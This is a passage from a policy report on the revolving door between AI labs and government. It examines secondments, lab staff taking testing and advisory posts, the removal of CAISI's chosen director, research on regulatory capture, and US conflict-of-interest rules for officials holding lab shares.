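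The president could achieve something similar without Congress. LawAI proposes an executive order that would let agencies hire the programme's graduates without making them compete against the public. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have this advantage. LawAI suggests that it last three years, so that someone could leave for a company job and still return easily. Managers on leave would probably benefit less than the younger recruits, since they already have jobs to go back to.

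The Digital Corps shows that early-career technologists will often stay in government if there are jobs for them. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that 87 percent of the 71 graduating fellows were continuing in full-time government jobs. But the Digital Corps was designed to lead to permanent posts, so its fellows, like Horizon's, may have already wanted to stay when they joined. The first Tech Force recruits started in May 2026, and their two-year terms end in 2028.

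## Secondments: staff lent to government by their employer

A secondee stays on the staff of the organisation that lends them, unlike a manager on leave at the Tech Force. The host government department directs their daily work, but the home employer still decides their promotion and next job. Departments can often arrange a secondment faster than a permanent appointment, but they have more reason to question whose interests the secondee is serving.

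### How a loan works

Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) sets out the terms on which companies can lend staff to the UK government. Departments borrow senior technical people, such as lead developers, for six to twelve months. The company and the department first negotiate a written agreement. The department agrees objectives with the secondee and reviews progress, while the home employer stays in touch, partly to discuss the person's career before they return.

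In most cases the company keeps paying the secondee's salary and the department reimburses the company. The department also pays VAT, because the secondment counts as a service it is buying. Secondees therefore don't take a pay cut, but a department that borrowed an engineer from an AI lab would either face a large bill or have to let the lab cover part of it.

Departments don't have to advertise these posts. The civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, but Law Insider's *Inward secondment agreement template* (2020) notes an exception for loans of up to two years. Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* says loans can be longer only for a specific business reason.

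Secondees must follow the Civil Service Code and the Official Secrets Act, and must declare shareholdings and any overlap between their two jobs. They may not disclose confidential information from the posting, even after they return. Yet Government Digital and Data tells employers that returning staff will use their new knowledge in their day jobs. Engineers can explain how a department works without breaking a confidence, but if they have read an unpublished rule, they cannot forget it when the company discusses what to build, and nobody outside the company would notice if it affected their advice.

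The Business Appointment Rules can restrict the jobs officials take for up to two years after they leave. Secondees who return to their old role don't normally have to apply for clearance, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on whether the agreement anticipated what the secondee would work on.

In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led the UK government's work on AI, sought 25 outside experts for year-long, part-time secondments. It called them fellows, although they stayed with their employers. The AI placements included regulation, according to *DSIT opportunities*, a page from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. On the same page, techUK promised employers that secondees would return with "new insights, connections, and strategic experience". A part-time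 secondee could work on AI regulation for the government while still working for a company that the regulation would cover.

### The Blair and Ellison institutes

*Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), an investigation for the news site openDemocracy, describes the best-known British cases. DSIT borrowed senior staff from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy founded by the former prime minister, and from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford. It also borrowed an employee from Faculty, a British company that sells AI software and advice.

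None of the three competes with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most advanced models, but the two institutes share a backer with a large stake in technology policy, Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle. He founded the Ellison Institute. The New Statesman reports that his foundation has given or pledged at least £257 million to the Blair Institute since 2021, and that Oracle has major commercial interests in who gets access to Britain's most valuable data.

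openDemocracy reported that the Blair Institute had hired the senior civil servant leading the government's AI programme and lent her straight back to her old job. The official, Laura Gilbert, had founded the data science team at 10 Downing Street and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools.

Other accounts differ on who lent Gilbert and for how much of the week. According to Women in Data's interview *Laura Gilbert's journey from physics to policy in the age of AI*, she left government in January 2025 and went "very briefly" to the Ellison Institute before the programme she was running moved to the Blair Institute. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*, a biography from her time at the Ellison Institute, describes one day a week on secondment to the Blair Institute and another at DSIT as an expert adviser. If the biography is accurate, the Ellison Institute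 was the lender, and one day a week was a much smaller commitment than her old job.

Gilbert replied that the Ellison Institute had briefly lent her to DSIT to help move her technical team into the department and hand over to an interim replacement. The Blair Institute also said she had agreed to help oversee the transfer. The Ellison Institute did not respond. After four months, Gilbert left to become the Blair Institute's head of AI.

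It is ordinary to want a former official back for a handover. openDemocracy was concerned that the loan might be a loophole in the rules that stop former officials from using their connections to lobby old colleagues. Being lent back is not evidence of lobbying, but it lets a former official keep working with those colleagues while on a new employer's payroll. DSIT could have avoided the problem by keeping Gilbert on the government payroll until the handover was complete.

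The Faculty secondment began in October 2024 and lasted four months. During the election campaign earlier that year, the company had lent an employee to Peter Kyle, who became the minister in charge of DSIT when Labour won. That employee worked one day a week for two months, and Labour valued the help at £36,000. It is unclear whether the same person later went to DSIT. The government would not describe the secondee's work there, and Faculty did not respond.

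Since the election, Faculty has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5million. The education and housing departments awarded them, not DSIT, so linking them to the secondment would require more evidence. Faculty and the Blair Institute have also gained access to ministers without seconding staff. In February 2026, the Treasury appointed both to a panel on the use of AI in public services. Gilbert is understood to have attended its first meeting for the Blair Institute, according to *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026).

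A government spokesperson made "no apologies for bringing cutting-edge expertise" into government from universities and industry, and said the usual ethics rules applied to all secondees. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, objected that staff from the Blair and Ellison institutes should not be helping to write technology policy at all.

### A claim about the AI Opportunities Action Plan

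One secondee did claim to have influenced policy. From November 2024, the Blair Institute paid for Tom Westgarth, one of its senior policy advisers, to work at DSIT for 11 months. Shone reports that Westgarth wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy. The institute replied that the secondment was public knowledge because Westgarth had announced it at the time.

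AI labs had an interest in the contents of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The plan mainly covers building computing infrastructure and getting more people to use AI, but it also lists a "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach" among the conditions for success.

Judging by the dates, Westgarth had little time to shape the plan. In July 2024, Kyle appointed Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to develop it, according to techUK's *Putting AI at the heart of Government’s agenda* (2024). Clifford's recommendations were due in September, according to DSIT's press release *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*. Westgarth arrived about two months after that deadline. The government published the plan, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), about two months later, on 13 January 2025, and labelled it an independent report.

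Westgarth could still have contributed a lot if Clifford finished late or officials revised the draft that winter. But the LinkedIn profile also mentions advising on "delivering" the plan and giving a "strategic steer" on its priorities. That could refer to the work after publication, which took up most of the secondment. People also tend to describe their past jobs favourably on LinkedIn.

Even if Westgarth did write several passages, we wouldn't know what the plan would have contained without him. Before the secondment began, the government had asked Clifford for ways to increase the use of AI, and the Blair Institute was already arguing that AI could save the public sector tens of billions of pounds a year. An adviser who shared the government's aims may have written what another official would have written. The institute could also have sent Clifford the same ideas without a secondment.

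A draft from October 2024 would help to settle the matter. Anyone could compare it with the published text and ask the officials involved who proposed each change and whether they had considered other wording. Without that evidence, we know only that a think tank paid for someone to work close to the drafting. That is a good reason to disclose the arrangement, but it does not establish that the policy changed.

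### British records of secondments

It is hard to find out how common these secondments are. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, DSIT minister Clark explained that individual units within the department arranged secondments and held the data. Clark could still say that DSIT had taken nobody on secondment from the consultancy Hakluyt since July 2024, and gave the same answer about the data company Palantir in a separate reply. So MPs can get an answer if they already know which company to ask about.

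Freedom of information requests may not show how many staff AI companies have lent to government. Someone asked the National Archives, a government body, how many people it had borrowed from AI and technology companies since July 2024, which companies had lent them and who had paid. It replied "Information not held" (*Secondments from AI & Tech Companies*). A full count would require a request to every department, and some might give the same reply.

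The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) no longer exists. The government divided its work among two other departments and the Cabinet Office in 2026, according to DSIT's page on the government website. Records that individual units kept may now be harder to trace.

### Loans to US agencies

American agencies borrow outside specialists under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which also lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) lists the eligible lenders: state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain other nonprofits. Companies are not eligible, so an AI lab cannot use the Act to lend an engineer. But a university could lend an agency a former lab engineer who had held a career post at the university for 90 days, and the engineer might still own shares in the lab.

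A secondment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. The home organisation keeps paying the secondee, and the agency refunds all, some or none of the cost. GAO examined 53 agreements at four agencies, chosen as likely frequent users of the Act, and found that the agencies refunded the full cost in 25. The Department of Energy asks home organisations to pay at least 15 percent, which saved it an average of $33,000 per secondment across seven secondments. NASA tried a similar rule but dropped it in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with could not pay.

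A secondee can have considerable authority. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, borrowed someone from a federally funded research centre to run AI programmes, and its officials credit one project with major advances in voice recognition. Since July 2022, government guidance has allowed secondees to lead projects and assign work to federal staff, but not to rate their performance or reward them.

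The law treats secondees as agency employees for most ethics rules. It is a crime for them to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their home employer's. Secondment agreements usually limit how they can use the agency's data and research afterwards. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had declined places because of restrictions on what they could do after leaving. Those candidates may have had the most outside work to lose, so stricter rules could also keep out people with current industry knowledge.

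The four agencies seldom used the Act. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, they reported borrowing staff 519 times, and borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of each agency's civilian workforce every year. They lent only 41 of their own people, mostly because they could not spare them for so long. Some parts of the Defense Department could not say whether they had used the Act, so the true totals may be higher.

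OPM, which oversees the scheme, could not give GAO an accurate total for the whole government. Its database showed one person on loan to the Department of Energy over a period in which the department counted 53. Agencies did not have to report people who stayed on their home employer's payroll, which was the only arrangement the four agencies used. GAO's earlier *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) found 3,996 agreements at 36 agencies over five years.

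GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM refused, partly because reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from borrowing people. GAO answered that OPM could ask agencies for their records from time to time, as GAO had done. Nothing had changed by May 2024, according to GAO's page on the report.

Agencies know even less about what the loans achieve. None of the four agencies formally evaluated how secondees performed, and the law did not require them to. Supervisors did follow secondees' work, and those at DARPA gave weekly feedback. In 2018, GAO recommended that the National Science Foundation, which borrows many scientists, evaluate what those scientists contributed to its results. The foundation had not fully done so by May 2021.

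The British digital programme plans a formal review at the end of each secondment to assess it against the objectives set at the start. If departments published even short versions of those reviews, outsiders could see whether a secondee had trained colleagues, built a tool or helped to write a policy.

### Company technologists in the military

Neither openDemocracy's investigation nor GAO's review identifies a secondee from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that the labs have lent nobody, because the British records are scattered and the American law excludes companies. The documented British lenders are think tanks, consultancies and a company that applies AI, and none of the public examples here involves a lab engineer who joined a ministry and then returned to their job at the lab.

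The US Defense Department can borrow company staff more directly, through its exchange program for cyber and IT specialists. An AI engineer might qualify, but the department buys and uses AI rather than regulating the labs.

Some senior people from AI companies have joined the Army Reserve. In June 2025, the Army created Detachment 201, a unit of part-time advisers to its leaders. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names the first four: Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer and an adviser at the AI lab Thinking Machines; and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. The Army made all four lieutenant colonels. Like secondees, they can work for the government while keeping their company jobs, but their companies did not lend them.

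Members must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. Three more joined in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer and a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) describes a similar effort to bring private-sector technologists into the Navy Reserve.

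People have disputed from the start whether the officers must stay out of decisions that affect their companies. In June 2025, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that they would not withdraw from business dealings with the Defense Department. A year later, an Army spokesman said that the officers had to recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, and that lawyers reviewed each assignment.

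Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, could stay out of an Army decision about Palantir while serving as an Army officer and still deal with the Pentagon on the company's behalf. General advice is harder to separate from business. An officer who helps shape the Army's approach to drones may affect what it buys years later without discussing a contract. Palantir has an $823 million Army contract, and Sankar reportedly holds shares and options worth more than $200 million. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, has asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break conflict-of-interest law.

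The first four officers influenced the Army's analysis of munitions supplies, its investments in arms factories and its early strategies for autonomous systems and for countering drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The strategies could count as governance outcomes if they changed how the Army tests or controls autonomous weapons. The Army has not said which parts of the strategies the officers changed, and The Next Web describes their contribution as advisory and brainstorming sessions.

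## Lasting moves between AI labs and government

Someone who moves permanently between an AI lab and government avoids a secondee's most obvious conflict of interest, which comes from having an employer to return to. They may have a less visible conflict instead, because their next job could be with any company that might hire them.

### What a lasting move carries

Much of what an engineer knows is hard to write down. Suppose a lab tells a government testing body that its new model failed to plan a cyberattack. Someone who has run such tests would ask how many attempts the model had, which software tools it could use, and whether the lab ran the test before or after training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A poor score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. A visitor on a six-month posting can ask these questions too, but a permanent employee can also redesign the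 body's own tests, train colleagues and stay to test the next model.

People who move between labs and government also bring their contacts. An official who used to work at a lab knows whom to call about an odd test result, and a lab that hires a former official learns who really makes the decisions in a department. This knowledge becomes less useful as those contacts change jobs.

The third thing is an expectation about future work. A secondee's host knows which company the person will return to and can keep them off work that affects it. An official with no set employer to return to might hope for an offer from any of several labs, and could try to earn one by being very good at the job or by being lenient with possible employers. That hope can affect officials' decisions long before they leave government, and even if they never do.

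### From the labs into government

Jade Leung joined the British government in 2023 from OpenAI, where she had worked on the governance of advanced AI, including regulation and safety protocols, and had not built models. She became chief technology officer of AISI and later also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. In September 2026, the government announced that she would give up both full-time roles because of personal circumstances and become AISI's Vice-Chair and a security adviser to its AI Taskforce.

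The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits Leung with a leading role in establishing AISI and helping to build its technical research. The AI minister also thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for the AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. A farewell notice is bound to be generous, and this one doesn't separate her contribution from her colleagues'. But her posts show how much a lasting move can change someone's access. Within three years of leaving OpenAI, she was advising the Prime Minister on subjects well beyond model safety.

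She has not returned to a lab. She can hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre, alongside her new government roles.

Researchers have also moved from labs to government. Geoffrey Irving led safety research at Google DeepMind and worked at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In 2024, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had since founded a nonprofit research group, became head of AI safety at the US institute that is now CAISI. In 2026, the US government chose someone directly from a lab to lead CAISI.

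### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. Before that, Burns was lead author of the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a much stronger one. A government testing body faces a similar problem when it judges models that may outperform its own staff at some tasks.

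The Commerce Department picked Burns as director in April 2026 and replaced him within days. There are two accounts of what happened. Mitchell (2026) reported the department's version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Burns was still completing new-staff paperwork when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

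According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the administration asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job and that many people blamed its hostility towards Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). Khanna asked for the department's specific reasons by 1 September.

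The accounts conflict on whether Burns had taken up the post, but less on the reason. A new director can easily still be completing paperwork after four days, and "a different direction" is compatible with almost any motive. The Post's explanation also fits the timing, since Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

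Burns listed the Anthropic job on LinkedIn, so the White House could easily have found it. Perhaps the Commerce Department chose Burns without consulting the White House, or perhaps White House officials knew about the job and only later saw it as a problem. Neither account mentions any doubt about Burns's competence or any undeclared financial interest.

### Who led CAISI afterwards

Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technical research nonprofit. He resigned in July 2026 after about three months. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its statement called Fall the next director. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House forced Fall out too.

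Fall was the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, points out that the vacancy came at an awkward time, because Washington was rethinking how to oversee the most advanced models.

Arvind Raman took over as acting director of CAISI. He had become head of NIST three weeks earlier and had previously run the engineering school at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still did not have one in November.

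Fall and Raman had both managed scientists for many years. Neither came from an AI lab, so CAISI had to learn how labs work from more junior staff or from the labs themselves.

### From government into the labs

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, now works for Anthropic, whose models the institute tested. She became director in early 2024 and left in February 2025. During that year the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025. She is the company's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

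No public evidence suggests that Kelly treated Anthropic well in the hope of a job offer, though only about a month separated the two jobs. The institute also signed agreements with Anthropic's main rival, and a regulator would want pre-release testing from both companies. To investigate further, an outsider would need to see the negotiations or the test reports on each company's models.

Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology and national security policy at President Biden's National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

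Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, co-led the expert group that advised California on the most advanced AI models. The group's recommendations helped shape SB 53, the state's law on AI safety and whistleblowers. In January 2026, Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic announced that he stepped down from the trust to join the company, and he became its global affairs chief in August, according to the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Rules written for departing officials may not cover outside advisers like Cuéllar, even those who have influenced a law.

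By hiring these people, none of whom is an engineer, Anthropic gained an understanding of how governments make decisions, and possibly some useful contacts.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, has counted 98 former senior Biden staff at companies in the AI industry. In the group's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) describes the revolving door as one of the industry's tools for getting what it wants, from lax regulation to lucrative contracts. A count of hires cannot show whether hiring former officials brings companies these benefits. The total also covers staff from any part of the executive branch and employers such as Amazon and Meta that do much besides AI, so it is a poor guide to how many officials who worked on AI policy later joined a lab. The group acknowledges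 that the Trump administration may have pushed out some of the career officials.

Moves under President Trump have followed a similar pattern outside the labs. In July, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, was returning to his former employer, Palantir.

### Former chief AI officers

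To learn where people go after a government job, it is better to track everyone who held it than to list those who joined AI companies, because such a list leaves out everyone who did something else. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* did this for 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who oversee how a federal agency uses AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

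Travis Hoppe spent 15 years in federal service, mostly in health data, and was the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He is now chief AI officer at the company GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. Taka Ariga, a former chief AI officer at OPM, now heads Sol Imagination, according to GovCIO Media's *Taka Ariga’s Take on Scaling AI After Public Service*.

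The Brookings result makes it harder to treat a later job as a reward for favours. If a data specialist in government becomes a data specialist at a company, their expertise is enough to explain the move. But 27 people is a small group, and chief AI officers mostly manage and buy technology for their own agencies. A lab has less to gain from their goodwill than from the goodwill of someone who tests its models or drafts the rules it must follow. Where people later work also doesn't show how they behaved in office, which studies of other professions have tried to measure.

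### What contacts are worth

Companies that hire former officials might be paying for their expertise or their contacts. The two are hard to separate, because most people acquire both in the same job. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) distinguishes them by using US lobbying records from 1998 to 2008 to examine what happened to lobbyists' revenue when the senator they had once worked for left office.

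When a senator left office, revenue fell by 24 percent for lobbyists who had been that senator's aides. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The former aides still had their expertise, so revenue should hardly have changed if clients were paying only for that. Access to a particular person therefore accounted for a substantial part of these lobbyists' income. The remaining three quarters could reflect skill, other contacts or both.

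The study measures what clients paid, and clients can overpay for access that changes no votes. But it helps interpret the hiring at Anthropic. Chhabra and Kelly joined after Biden left office, when their closest contacts had mostly lost power. Anthropic may have wanted their knowledge, or it may have been betting that their former colleagues would return to government under a later Democratic president. The Revolving Door Project suspects the second motive and says AI companies are hedging their bets.

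In the short run, the hires may even have reduced the company's access. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that they annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration. By June 2025, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican as its head of government relations.

### Toughness as a qualification

Officials might also behave differently with their next job in mind. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Many of these lawyers later join private law firms that defend companies against the SEC. They could prepare for that move by treating the firms' clients leniently, or by showing how formidable they are in court.

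The team traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how tough each case was by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Cases tended to be tougher when the lawyers on them later left for private law firms.

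This does not prove that the prospect of a job made anyone work harder. Able lawyers may win bigger penalties and receive more job offers simply because they are able. The study also covers only cases that the SEC had already taken to court. Before that point, a lawyer could quietly please a future employer by recommending that the SEC drop an investigation.

### Leniency towards future employers

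Patent examiners behaved differently. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office to data on which examiners later worked for firms that file patent applications. The records are detailed enough to check whether an examiner was generous to every applicant or only to a later employer.

Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have offered them a job, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other explanations fit this pattern less well. For example, an examiner's admiration for the firm that later hired them would not explain why they were also generous to similar firms that never hired them. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them less often.

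### Why the studies disagree

Both the SEC lawyers and the patent examiners were looking for jobs at law firms, so the difference probably comes from how the official's decisions affect the employer, not from the type of employer. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets paid whether its client wins or loses, and tough SEC enforcement may bring it more clients, so it has little reason to resent a lawyer who beat it in court. A patent firm's clients want patents, so each lenient decision helps the firm directly.

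The visibility of the work also matters. An SEC case is public, so opposing lawyers can see how well the government's side performs. An examiner makes hundreds of small judgements that few people read, and one more approval looks like ordinary discretion. A strict examiner may be just as skilled but has fewer chances to impress anyone.

Timing may also matter, since the commissioners in von Knebel's brief became friendlier to industry only in their final year. An official can build a reputation for toughness over several years and then soften once they have a particular employer in mind.

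### Which AI jobs resemble which study

No comparable study exists for AI officials, and there may be too few of them to conduct one. The best available approach is to ask, for each job, who would benefit from a lenient decision and who would notice it.

| Government job | Closest result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tester of AI models who publishes findings | SEC lawyers | Finding a dangerous fault displays the skill that labs' own safety teams need |
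| Tester whose findings stay confidential | Patent examiners | Few people would notice a weak test, and the lab benefits from a good result |
| Official who decides whether a lab's safety report is adequate | Patent examiners | The decision involves a lot of discretion and directly helps or hurts a possible employer |
| Lawyer who brings a public case against a lab | SEC lawyers | Other lawyers can see the quality of the work |
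| White House adviser or legislator's aide | Lobbyists | Part of the person's value depends on former colleagues staying in power |
| Agency's chief AI officer | None closely | The main risk is favouring a supplier, and Brookings found mostly continuous careers |

Testers appear twice because the same person could face either set of incentives, depending on what the government publishes. A tester at AISI who finds a new way around a model's safeguards and can publish it under their own name has a strong addition to their CV. If the result stays secret, the only people in the industry who know how strict the tester was work at the lab that failed. Publication therefore helps testers benefit from being good at their jobs, as well as informing the public. There are sound security reasons to keep some findings secret, but even a short public summary that names the testers would help.

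The comparison with SEC lawyers is still too optimistic in one respect, because those lawyers joined firms that defend the accused, whereas an AI tester would join the accused company itself. Only a few labs build the most advanced models, so a tester who antagonizes one also loses a large share of possible employers. But the labs compete for the same staff, and a tester who embarrassed one might appeal to another.

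The pay gap between government and the labs strengthens either incentive, because an official who expects such a large raise has more reason to think about how to get it than a lawyer or examiner who expects a smaller one.

If AISI and CAISI kept records of who ran each test, they could adapt the patent study's method to compare how strictly a tester judged models from the lab that later hired them and models from rival labs. With only a handful of departures a year, there would be too few cases to draw general conclusions for a long time, though a single extreme case might justify rechecking the tests.

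### Why one dismissal may deter others

Burns's removal could affect other candidates. A candidate can sell shares, stay out of decisions about a former employer or promise not to go back, but can't change where they used to work. If a past job at Anthropic is enough to end an appointment, all of the company's current and former researchers have to consider that risk before accepting a senior post.

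Suppose an engineer who earns $400,000 a year at a lab is offered a two-year government post at $200,000 a year. The engineer knows the move will cost $400,000 in pay, and may accept that to do important work. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the government will withdraw the job in the first week, after the engineer has resigned from the lab, the expected time in the post falls from 24 months to about 19. An engineer whose job is withdrawn may also have lost unvested shares, and has to look for work after a public rejection. These figures are invented, but they show why even a modest risk can matter to someone already making a financial sacrifice.

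Researchers at other labs might also worry, because a company in favour with one president can fall out with the next, or with the same one a year later. Candidates with political protection or little to give up may be the least worried, and they do not necessarily know the most about testing models.

A Democratic administration could create a similar risk. The Revolving Door Project is tracking former Biden officials at AI companies whom it considers likely to hold power under a future Democratic president. If that president refused to appoint anyone who had worked at a lab, fewer officials would bring a company's priorities into government. But this would also discourage officials from spending a few years at a lab to learn how it works, and would treat someone who left in protest the same as a loyal executive.

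Nobody has measured how many people Burns's removal deterred from applying, and doing so would be difficult because people who decide not to apply leave no record. CAISI's long wait for a permanent director is consistent with a deterrent effect, but it could have other causes, such as government pay and how quickly the previous director left. Any deterrent effect may also be smaller for junior posts, which the White House is less likely to notice.

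The government could at least reduce the risk to candidates. The Commerce Department could settle any White House objections before asking someone to resign from a lab, and tell candidates in writing which past employers would rule them out. A lab could agree to take an engineer back if the appointment fell through within the first few months, but the engineer would then start the government job with a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

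## Conflict-of-interest rules and how they hold up

An official who owns shares in an AI lab, or expects to go back to one, has a reason to be lenient with it. Governments therefore make officials disclose such interests and then either give them up or stay out of decisions that affect them. The United States mostly does this through federal law, which allows prison sentences for the worst breaches. Britain relies more on terms that each appointee agrees with a department.

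### Joining the US government

New officials first disclose their finances. The most senior file public reports, while others whose work could raise a conflict, including CAISI's technical staff, file confidential ones. An ethics official can then compare each person's shares and past jobs with their planned duties.

A federal agency can require an employee to sell shares if owning them would disqualify the employee from work central to the job, though no law bans every federal employee from owning shares in a particular company. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the example of an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer and is being considered for a post developing a new fighter. The Air Force can make selling the stock a condition of the post. Employees usually get up to 90 days to sell and may be able to defer the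 tax.

Officials who keep their shares may need to recuse themselves, which means staying out of a decision altogether. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take a substantial part in a matter in which they have a financial interest. The regulations limit this to matters with a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. The law also counts the interests of the official's spouse and minor children, any employer of the official, and anyone with whom the official has an arrangement about a future job. Selling shares therefore doesn't remove the conflict for an engineer on leave from a lab that has promised to take them back, because the law treats the lab's financial interests like the engineer's own.

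Section 208 applies to "particular matters", which concern specific people or companies, or an identifiable group of them. Contracts count, as does a safety standard for trucks on interstate highways, but a change in how the tax authorities calculate depreciation doesn't, because it affects such a large and varied group. An AI rule that binds only the few companies building the most advanced models looks much more like the truck standard.

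US conflict-of-interest rules exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, officials can work on a contract or case if they and their immediate family own no more than $15,000 of shares in the companies it affects. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised that limit from $5,000. For work on a general rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all affected companies. The exemption does not cover shares in privately held labs.

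An agency can also grant a waiver if it determines in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Members of the public can request a copy of the waiver.

*Personal and business relationships* (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) sets out a milder restriction for people who have cut every financial tie to a company. For a year after resigning from the company, officials must stay out of matters involving it as a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. Their agency can let them take part anyway if it needs them badly enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission might keep a new employee off an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage they had just left, but let them review one of its routine filings. Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department briefly chose to run CAISI, could have led it while leaving decisions about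 Anthropic's tests to a colleague for a year.

The one-year restriction does not cover general rules. An engineer who left a lab last week, with no shares in it and no promise of a job there, could legally help write a testing standard that the lab must meet.

Recusal keeps officials out of decisions, but they still have the information they already know. Agencies can withhold files from a recused official, and officials are barred from using non-public information to benefit themselves or a later employer, even after they leave government. For example, a government tester who has studied one lab's unreleased model must not describe it to another lab. But if the tester advised the other lab, it would be hard to prove that the advice drew on knowledge of that model.

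Section 209 bars a lab from topping up an engineer's government salary, but allows the engineer to stay in a former employer's pension or stock bonus plan. Sections 208 and 209 do not cover congressional staff, who follow Congress's own ethics rules. This is one reason outside organisations can pay for AI fellows in senators' offices.

In 2026, the Department of Justice advised that Section 209 allows Tech Force managers on leave from their companies to keep their existing vesting schedules, which entitle them to company shares in stages. The department wrote that ethics laws should not create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruitment, according to MeriTalk. But OPM had asked it to assume that managers would stay out of any matter affecting their company, so the opinion does not address how much useful work they can do while holding the shares.

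### An engineer with $1 million in unvested shares

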